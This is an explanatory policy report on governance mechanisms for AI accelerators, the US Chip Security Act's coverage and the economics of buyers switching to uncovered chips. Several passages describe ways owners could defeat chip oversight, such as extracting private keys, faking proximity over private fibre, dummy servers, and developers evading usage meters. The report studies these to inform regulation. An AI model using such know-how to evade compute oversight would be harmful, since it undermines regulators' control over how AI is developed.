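# Substitution toward AI chips that carry no governance mechanism

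## What a governance mechanism on an AI chip does

An accelerator is a chip that does the calculations AI systems need. Most accelerators today are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

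Export controls act mainly at the point of sale, but a chip can be moved afterwards. Several proposals would therefore add a governance mechanism, which is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that lets someone other than the user verify or limit where or how the chip runs. Firmware is the low-level program that a manufacturer installs on a device and can later update. The best-known proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks on certain advanced chips. Congress was still considering the bill at the end of November 2026. Chips subject to such a rule are covered chips, and all others are uncovered. Substitution occurs when buyers switch from covered to uncovered chips because of the rule or its enforcement. The strength of their incentive to switch would depend partly on how the mechanism affects them, and proposed mechanisms range from a rough indication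 of a chip's location to a remote off-switch.

### Accelerators and the companies that handle them

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, accelerators run examples through it, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat the cycle an enormous number of times. A frontier training run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and because the chips must keep exchanging results, the links between them matter as well as the speed of each chip. When people use a finished model, which engineers call inference, the weights stay fixed and the accelerators only run new inputs through them. A single server may be enough for one copy of a model, but a popular service needs many copies.

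Even a fast chip sits idle if a model's weights reach it slowly. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips and mount them beside the accelerator, an arrangement called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Without HBM, large models run slowly, especially when they generate text, because the chip must reread the weights at each step.

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design accelerators and hire foundries, factories that make chips to other companies' designs, to manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of Nvidia's chips, and *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023 at over 90 percent. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, relies chiefly on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Foundries call each generation of their manufacturing a process node and label it with a length, such as 7 or 5 nanometres. A smaller number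 marks a newer generation with denser transistors, which fits more arithmetic into the same area and usually uses less energy for it, though the number no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

A finished accelerator may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches an end user. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies export controls at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling. Many end users are cloud companies, including neoclouds, whose business is renting out GPUs. The person whose model runs on a chip may live in another country and never own a chip.

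### Remote attestation

Most of the other mechanisms depend on a chip being able to prove its identity. In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant checker cryptographic proof of its identity and sometimes of the software it runs. The manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside the chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the chip signed them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares this to the way mobile networks check a phone's serial number against a list of stolen handsets.

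Attestation discloses a chip's identity but does not by itself restrict how the chip is used. Recent Nvidia products need no new hardware for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, describes the parts already in the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU: keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a start-up routine that verifies signed firmware, and reports that a remote party can check. Proving what a chip has been computing is much harder. The systems Ansari reviewed could not yet attest to a job spread over several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands.

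Nvidia already sells chips that work with a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program that customers install on their servers. It reads data from the GPUs without altering them and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The tool works with Hopper chips (which include the H100) and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer two. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that the company gave no start date and did not say what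 happens to an operator that declines.

### Ping-based location verification

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its export authorisation says it should be. Satellite positioning is the obvious candidate and a poor one. Its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS points to researchers who built a device that faked them for about $200. The leading alternative measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and come back. It goes like this:

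1. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The chip could not have prepared its answer in advance, because the number was new, and a different device closer to the landmark could not have answered in its place without the key.
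4. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The conversion is simple. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 km a second, which is 200 km per millisecond. If T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × T.

A round trip of 10 ms means 5 ms each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 km to that limit, whether the delay comes from the cable, a queue or the chip computing its signature.

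Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, the nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is close to 1,900 km from it. Any reply that arrives in less than about 19 ms rules out Hainan, so a 10 ms reply does so comfortably. A 25 ms reply would be inconclusive, since the chip might be in Hainan or might be in Malaysia on a congested line. A 10 ms reply also wouldn't distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, which is only about 300 km from Kuala Lumpur. Ruling out Singapore requires a round trip under 3 ms, so the landmark would have to be very near the chip.

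An owner can always delay a chip's reply to the location check to make the chip look further away than it is, but cannot easily make it look closer. Added delay does little to help a smuggler who wants the chip to appear to be in Malaysia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that it produces a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which can prompt an investigation.

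Even a chip that is where it should be may be unable to prove it, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. Even with no other delay, the chip at one end of that route could prove only that it was within 11,050 km of the other. Verifiers can shrink the estimate by combining several landmarks and by allowing for the usual congestion in a region. But if they allow for congestion, someone with a private fibre line that carries no other traffic may beat the expected time and make a chip seem closer than it is. Radio links can also carry signals faster than light travels in fibre. A cautious verifier can prevent such cheating by calculating with the full speed of light, about 300,000 km a second, but this extends the 10 ms limit from 1,000 to 1,500 km, and many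 chips can then no longer prove they are where they should be. In the modest trials that IAPS ran with real ping times, this may have happened in more than half of cases.

Estimates of the method's precision differ. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error below 10 km where landmarks are plentiful, while Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet's account of CSET's work, gives about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Either would be precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to reliably tell which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

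The chip's owner discloses little, because the ping gives the chip's rough location but doesn't reveal its data or workload. The ping also doesn't reveal who is renting the chip, so it would not detect a Chinese company using a properly located GPU in Malaysia over the internet. The check doesn't restrict the chip's operation, so a chip in the wrong country keeps running until somebody acts on the report.

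The hardware demands are also small. James Petrie, a hardware-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's chips already hold the necessary key and that a firmware update would be enough. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, the generation for which Nvidia's own tool offers no attestation. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, describes a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most robust and feasible way to verify location, but warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

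### Metering, renewable licences and kill switches

A usage meter counts the operations that a chip performs. Regulators are interested because the total number of operations in a training run is a rough proxy for the capability of the resulting model. The meter shows how much computing an owner has done but does not by itself limit it. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory traffic and power, so a basic meter could use existing hardware. But engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A meter that resists cheating needs new circuits, or a separate security processor in a sealed case around the accelerator. Ansari quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years before enough of the new chips are in service. An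 add-on could come sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a version that only attests to location would take one to two years to develop, plus a year to produce it and retrofit existing chips.

A renewable licence goes further by restricting the chip directly. To keep working at full speed, the chip needs a signed certificate from an authority, which expires after a set time or a set amount of computing. Under one scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its performance. Intel On Demand, a commercial product, works similarly by unlocking features on processors that customers already have. A licence need not reveal anything about the owner's work, though the authority could demand a location check or a meter reading before each renewal. Existing attestation hardware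 could support a simple version. To withstand a determined state, Petrie has proposed scattering some 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each able to halt a piece of essential logic. At about 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. They would have to be in the design before the foundry makes the chip.

A kill switch lets an outside party disable a chip remotely. A chip with a kill switch keeps running until it receives an order to stop, whereas a licensed chip stops unless its licence is renewed. An authority can therefore achieve much the same effect as a kill switch, more slowly, by refusing to renew a licence. Geofencing disables or slows a chip outside an approved area. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argued in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much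 Bigger Concern For Chips* that location verification hardly adds a new way to attack a chip, but that a remote shutdown function does, because an untrusted party might gain control of it. A kill switch in firmware would be easier to build than one in hardware but also easier for an owner to remove, so the serious designs again require new silicon. The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch or geofencing, according to the bill text quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund.

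### The limits of the hardware

All of these functions run on a machine held by the person they are meant to check. If an owner extracts the chip's private key, a device anywhere can sign in the chip's name, and the ping then measures the distance to that device instead of the chip. On Nvidia's chips the key is inside the silicon, and extracting it takes highly specialised tools, but a government or a large smuggling ring might find the expense worthwhile. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. In small tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security problems of on-chip verification as severe and unsolved.

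A manufacturer can update the firmware on chips already in use if the hardware holds a suitable key and the owner installs the update. New circuits can only be added to chips that have not been made yet, and a mechanism on Nvidia's chips has no effect on Huawei's. Inspections and electricity meters work with any brand of chip, but they monitor it from outside, and power use alone is not enough to distinguish an AI training run from a climate simulation.

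A governance mechanism affects only the chips that carry it. A buyer who dislikes the ping, or fears that a licence or a kill switch will follow, can turn to Chinese accelerators, GPUs that predate the rule, or perhaps one day the light-based and analog chips that startups are developing. What happens to the rule if enough buyers do this?

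## Which chips the Chip Security Act would cover

How much computing power buyers could get by switching to uncovered chips depends on which chips a rule leaves out. The Chip Security Act has gone through several versions since May 2025. Its core list of covered chips has barely changed, but members of Congress have lengthened the deadlines and given exporters alternatives to a location check on the chip itself. The bill was not yet law as of 3 December 2026.

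### The smuggling cases behind the bill

The sponsors want to catch diversion, the smuggling or onward transfer of a covered chip to a place or user not authorised to have it. A House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had developed its model on Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays that committee's press release, describes the bill as a response to these concerns. The release also cites a November 2025 indictment in which the Justice Department accused three Chinese nationals of smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

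The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The indictment gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The press release appears to describe the same case and puts the value of the chips in the billions of dollars. The day before the vote, the Justice Department announced charges against two Americans and a Chinese national over 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*. That is about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of a server than of one GPU.

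The editorial also describes another case, in which the defendants allegedly hid what they were doing by setting up dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and attach labels. Dummy servers matter for the design of the bill because an inspector who counts machines might accept one, but it has no private key and so could not answer a ping.

The most recent allegations, reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), are that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. In October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November Huang acknowledged an affair with her. China's foreign ministry called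 the espionage allegations unfounded. Huang was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* credits the affair and his testimony to Congress with reviving the chip bills. The affair is not itself evidence that anyone diverted a chip.

These are charges and allegations, not convictions, and they give little idea of how much smuggling occurs. If the estimate Tavenner cites is right, prosecutors have probably found only some of the smuggling.

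### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 1705, whose official text is the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act*. Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster sponsor the House bill, H.R. 3447, which followed the same plan. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the House bill's original text under the title *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). Both bills would have given the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, about six months to require location verification on covered chips.

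Commerce would also have had to study stronger mechanisms, which in the House bill included ways to verify a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The bill had no clause on kill switches, but a remote off-switch would fit the second description well. Commerce would then have had to impose any mechanism it judged appropriate. A foreign buyer who read the original bill therefore had some reason to see the location check as a first step.

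Two months later a revised draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the six months to a year, added on-site audits to the accepted mechanisms and introduced a clause on kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the substitute's main provisions. In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), Congress's annual defence bill.

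| | May 2025 bills | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress within 210 days |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Reliably verify whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable | The same, as far as it fits the report's recommendations |
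| Accepted mechanisms | Any technical or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, attestations, location checks or others | On-site audits, attestations, location checks or others |
| Reports of diversion | Licence holders must report credible information | Commerce must require a report when a mechanism cannot rule out diversion | Commerce may require such a report |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Study within one year; Commerce must impose what it finds appropriate | Study within two years; Commerce may impose them | Study within two years; Commerce may impose them |

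In all three, a chip needs a mechanism when somebody exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. This applies whether or not the destination is risky, so a shipment to Germany would count as much as one to Malaysia. The June amendment would, however, let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The June amendment would first require Commerce to consult companies and outside experts, compare the costs of possible mechanisms and recommend a set of them in a report. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the proposed regulations 60 days after it. The final rule and the mechanisms would be due by the end of December 2027. Any stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to study them and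 another two to impose them. Rehman objects that such periods are far too long and wants Commerce to act well before the deadlines.

### Covered chips without a mechanism on the chip

The widest change since May 2025 is in what counts as a mechanism. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a summary and cost estimate of the committee version, mentions on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. The June amendment spells out four options:

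- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- a ping from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware
- any other mechanism, or combination, that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

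Commerce would choose among the options. An audit adds no function to the chip, so it is not a governance mechanism in the sense used here. A chip could therefore be covered by the Act and carry nothing that a buyer would notice. To use the second option, an American company would also have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A large American cloud company with data centres abroad could probably do this. Foreign operators would more likely face audits or pings, and they are also the buyers most likely to consider chips from elsewhere.

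Rehman's main objection to the audits is that they are "periodic". An operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. The dummy servers in the warehouse support this objection. Commerce could write surprise visits into its regulations, but the definition wouldn't require it to.

Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act would direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. But the clause would not ban Commerce from requiring them, and another line preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law. A buyer could conclude that this Act would not force a kill switch onto the chip, but a later rule still could.

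### Where the bill stood on 3 December 2026

Neither chamber had passed the Chip Security Act as a standalone bill. Its supporters were relying on the NDAA, the annual defence bill, because Congress almost always passes it. The House approved its version of the NDAA on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, before the Senate had begun its debate, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. By November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version contained the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills: the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, promised to work to keep the Senate's provisions in the final bill. The Trump administration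 had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

Most recently, on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays the news from Politico. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He is not a neutral forecaster, and the measures that pass might not include the Chip Security Act. Negotiators could also change any of the terms above before a final vote.

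### The thresholds in 3A090

Commerce gives each type of controlled product a code, called an Export Control Classification Number. The May 2025 and June 2026 definitions of a covered product both rely mainly on two codes, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Both definitions also include codes ending in ".z", which apply to products that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 criteria but that Commerce lists mainly under another heading, such as encryption equipment.

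A chip falls under 3A090 mainly because of its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed that takes account of the size of the numbers the chip works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers.

A chip's speed can vary with bit length, and its TPP is the highest product of the two. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The newer H100 performs about 989 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 15,800.

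The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It prevents a designer from avoiding the rule by selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one. Under the thresholds that Commerce set in October 2023, a data-centre chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
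- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

The A100 narrowly meets the first test. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market so that it would meet none of the three. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9.

Commerce uses the same codes and measure in its other rules. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send such chips to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The rule covers renting chips over the internet, which a location check would not detect.

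The classification does not depend on the brand. The Act would cover AMD and Nvidia accelerators above the thresholds, as well as a small American startup's chip if it is fast enough and sold for data centres. A foreign buyer could not avoid the Act by switching American suppliers.

The June amendment narrows the list to products designed or marketed for data centres, and it excludes central processing units and the chips in network switches. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, would need no mechanism despite its TPP of about 5,300, because Nvidia doesn't sell it for data centres. But the definition also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which might give Commerce some room to include chips designed to fall just under a threshold.

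### What falls outside

**Chips designed and made in China.** This gap comes from the limits of US jurisdiction. A Huawei accelerator can easily meet the performance criteria, and the June amendment has a term for such products, "foreign covered integrated circuit products". But when a Chinese company designs a chip, a Chinese foundry makes it and a Chinese customer buys it, none of them needs anything from Commerce at the time of sale. The United States does claim authority over some foreign goods that depend on American technology, under the foreign direct product rule. The July 2025 draft would have expressly authorised Commerce to issue such a rule for covered chips. Commerce could use such a rule to pressure a data centre in Malaysia that wanted to buy from Huawei, especially if the operator also wanted Nvidia chips. Commerce would have much less power over a sale inside China.

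The June amendment would also exempt companies that only manufacture chips to other companies' designs from the requirements for mechanisms, although limits on jurisdiction did not make this exemption necessary. TSMC would therefore have no duty to check the chips it makes.

The text itself excludes chips below the thresholds. Commerce set those thresholds and could lower them, but this would mean regulating many more ordinary products. It is harder to tell whether light-based and analog accelerators meet the definition, because their designers do not always describe performance in digital operations of a fixed bit length.

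**Chips already shipped.** The duty applies only to chips exported, re-exported or transferred after the rule takes effect. A GPU that reached a Malaysian data centre in 2025 could stay there without a mechanism for the rest of its working life, though the rule would cover it if its owner sold it to another Malaysian company. The June amendment would also let Commerce verify the location of chips that exporters have already sent abroad and keep a record of their users, which might help with the older stock. Congress could close part of this gap by requiring firmware updates for these chips, since many have the hardware for a ping. But owners of chips already in China have no reason to install the update, and American officials cannot make them.

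The one-year deadline would add to this stock, because the act would not yet require a mechanism on covered chips exported between the president's signature and the final rule. The original 180-day deadline would have roughly halved that period.

Congress has clear authority over chips sold and used inside the United States but has chosen not to use it here. The May 2025 bills regulated only exports and foreign transfers, and a clause in the June amendment confirms that it does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to chips in the United States. An American company therefore has no reason to switch chips to avoid the requirements. However, smugglers can still buy GPUs without location checks in the United States and illegally ship them abroad without a licence. Nvidia could close most of this gap by installing the same location-check firmware on every chip it sells.

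The June amendment includes a waiver, evidently in anticipation of some substitution. Commerce would have to assess each year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. It could then waive any of the Act's requirements if it found that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the rule. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Under the July 2025 draft, Commerce instead had to try a foreign direct product rule first and find that it wasn't enough. Neither version puts a number on "sufficient volume", so Commerce would have to work out how much computing foreign buyers could get from uncovered chips, and at what price.

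## Who would switch chips, and when switching would pay

How much computing moves to uncovered chips depends on who is buying. A cloud company in a third country can usually buy Nvidia's best chips lawfully, and a location check adds little to their cost. A Chinese laboratory cannot lawfully buy them, so it compares uncovered chips with smuggled or rented Nvidia chips. A developer who wants to escape oversight cares less about price than about what a mechanism would reveal. The same inequality can describe all three decisions, but with very different numbers.

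### What each buyer can choose from

The lawful buyer can accept the mechanism, rent from an American cloud company, or look for GPUs that left the United States before the rule. It could also try Huawei's Ascend accelerators, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using them "risks violating" US export rules and told users to confirm that the supplier had every authorisation it needed (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). An operator that also depends on Nvidia would have a lot to lose by ignoring the warning.

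Many of these buyers will face a location check even if Congress drops the Chip Security Act, because Nvidia plans to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The news agency IANS reports that the tool's checks will be used for Commerce's audits. The Act alone may therefore give neoclouds little additional reason to switch.

The Chinese laboratory can buy domestic accelerators, older GPUs already in China, or smuggled chips. Buying through a subsidiary in Singapore does not help, because Commerce also requires a licence when the buyer's parent company is Chinese, as Thubron notes in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The US and Chinese governments had both approved sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip older than the Blackwell generation, but CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported in November 2026 that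 Nvidia was no longer shipping it. Renting covered chips abroad was the laboratory's best option until the same month.

A developer who wants to escape oversight could be in any country. The simplest choice is to use ordinary Nvidia chips in an American data centre, where the Act would not require a mechanism. Even if the chips were abroad, a ping would not reveal what the developer was training. The developer has a reason to switch chips only if a later rule adds something like a usage meter or a renewable licence.

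### How the remote-access rule changed renting

The US Commerce Department had earlier advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Many Chinese laboratories trained their models in data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

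The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 closed most of this route by requiring a licence above 12 million TPP. The limit applies to companies from China, Macau and 21 other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that exceeding it takes 223 of Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips, or 28 servers of eight chips each. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), a weak source because it reposts an aggregator's article, gives a US rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour. At that price, a laboratory could rent about $14 million worth of B300 time a year from one data centre without a licence, which is far too little for a frontier training run.

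Commerce anticipated several ways around the limit:

- Data centres that share workloads count as one, even if only a digital link connects them.
- Access through an intermediary counts, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.
- The limit also applies to a customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).
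- A supplier must ask who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre won't say, Commerce presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.
- Operators that already rent out more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. The deadline is therefore 17 February 2027.

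The US Commerce Department now also claims that a 2023 rule already barred suppliers from sending chips to a data centre whose main user is a Chinese company. Operators who thought they were renting lawfully may have been breaking the rules for three years.

Chinese companies still have some routes to remote access. The text does not apply to data centres inside the United States, and Chinese companies are exploring ways to rent there and in Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders told the Journal that this would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that Commerce had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the bill to get that authority.

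The rule affects lawful buyers too. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has an American parent company and the parties file monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*, Nvidia has gone further and asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. A Malaysian operator that cannot get Nvidia chips at all has a much stronger reason to consider Huawei than one that can get them and only has to answer a ping.

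Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without location checks, the Commerce Department must either restrict exports broadly, which drives demand to Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. If so, location checks could reduce substitution by letting Commerce license sales it would otherwise refuse. The source is an advocacy page, and the argument holds only if Commerce does relax its licensing once the checks are in place.

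In countries outside the licensing list, covered chips may have become easier to buy. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule. A lawful buyer in Germany, for example, now has less reason to switch to other chips.

### The switching condition

Suppose a buyer has one large computing job to do, such as a training run. Five quantities matter:

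- C is the job's cost on covered chips, before any cost from the mechanism.
- t is the mechanism's cost as a share of C.
- R is the loss the buyer expects from being watched or cut off.
- k is the cost ratio, or the job's cost on uncovered chips divided by its cost on covered chips.
- S is the one-off cost of porting software, which means rewriting and testing it for different chips.

The buyer gains by switching if

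kC + S < (1 + t)C + R.

The left side is the total cost on uncovered chips, and the right side is the total cost on covered ones. Moving everything except R to one side gives

R > (k − 1 − t)C + S.

Suppose, for illustration, that a job costs $1 billion on covered chips, t is 1%, k is 2 and S is $100 million. The uncovered route then costs $2.1 billion and the covered route costs $1.01 billion plus R, so the buyer switches only if R is above $1.09 billion.

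One percent is probably too high an estimate of t for a location check. IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that worldwide verification would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year. If a single buyer with a $1 billion job paid for the whole network for a year, t would be 1.25%, but many owners would share the cost, which would lower t.

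The threshold also depends little on t. Raising t from 1% to 10% lowers it only from $1.09 billion to $1 billion, while lowering k from 2 to 1.2 brings it down to $290 million. With no expected loss, the buyer would switch only if k were below 0.91, meaning the uncovered chips did the job for more than 9% less. Porting costs matter less to a company with many jobs, because it pays most of S once. Over five such jobs, S comes to $20 million per job, and the threshold falls to $1.01 billion.

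R can be treated as the probability of a cutoff multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the job produces a model worth $3 billion to the buyer, who would lose all of it if an authority cut off the chips. Switching would make sense only if the buyer put the chance of a cutoff above 36%. A lawful buyer who puts it at 1% has an R of $30 million, far too little to justify switching. Buyers who distrust American chips may put the chance much higher, and they will decide based on their own estimate, even if it is wrong.

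For the developer avoiding oversight, R depends almost entirely on the type of mechanism. With only a location check, R is close to zero and the developer stays with Nvidia. If a meter were certain to expose the run and lead an authority to stop it, R would rise to the full $3 billion. The developer would then switch even at twice the price, if it could afford the extra $1.1 billion and find enough chips.

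### Smuggling premiums and the Chinese laboratory

A laboratory that buys smuggled chips pays a premium to the smuggler, which takes the place of t. If m is this premium as a share of C, the laboratory switches to uncovered chips if

kC + S < (1 + m)C + R.

R now includes the risk of chip seizures or US sanctions on the buyer. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, an April 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, describes Chinese companies that avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because of these risks. Nvidia also refuses to service smuggled systems.

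Reuters found that an eight-chip B300 server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China in April, up from 4 million yuan in late 2025. Its sources linked the sharpest rise to a smuggling crackdown and the March prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder, though strong demand also contributed. The Financial Times later reported a price of more than 8 million yuan, according to Thubron. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers were asking $3 million or more by late November.

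The table shows the highest k at which the laboratory would switch at these prices, assuming that R is zero, S is a tenth of C, and servers are the only cost of the job. The June row uses April's US price.

| Date | Server price in China | Server price in the US | Premium m | Laboratory switches if k is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $589,000 | $500,000 | 18% | 1.08 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 82% | 1.72 |
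| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $550,000 | 100% | 1.90 |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million | $550,000 | 445% | 5.35 |

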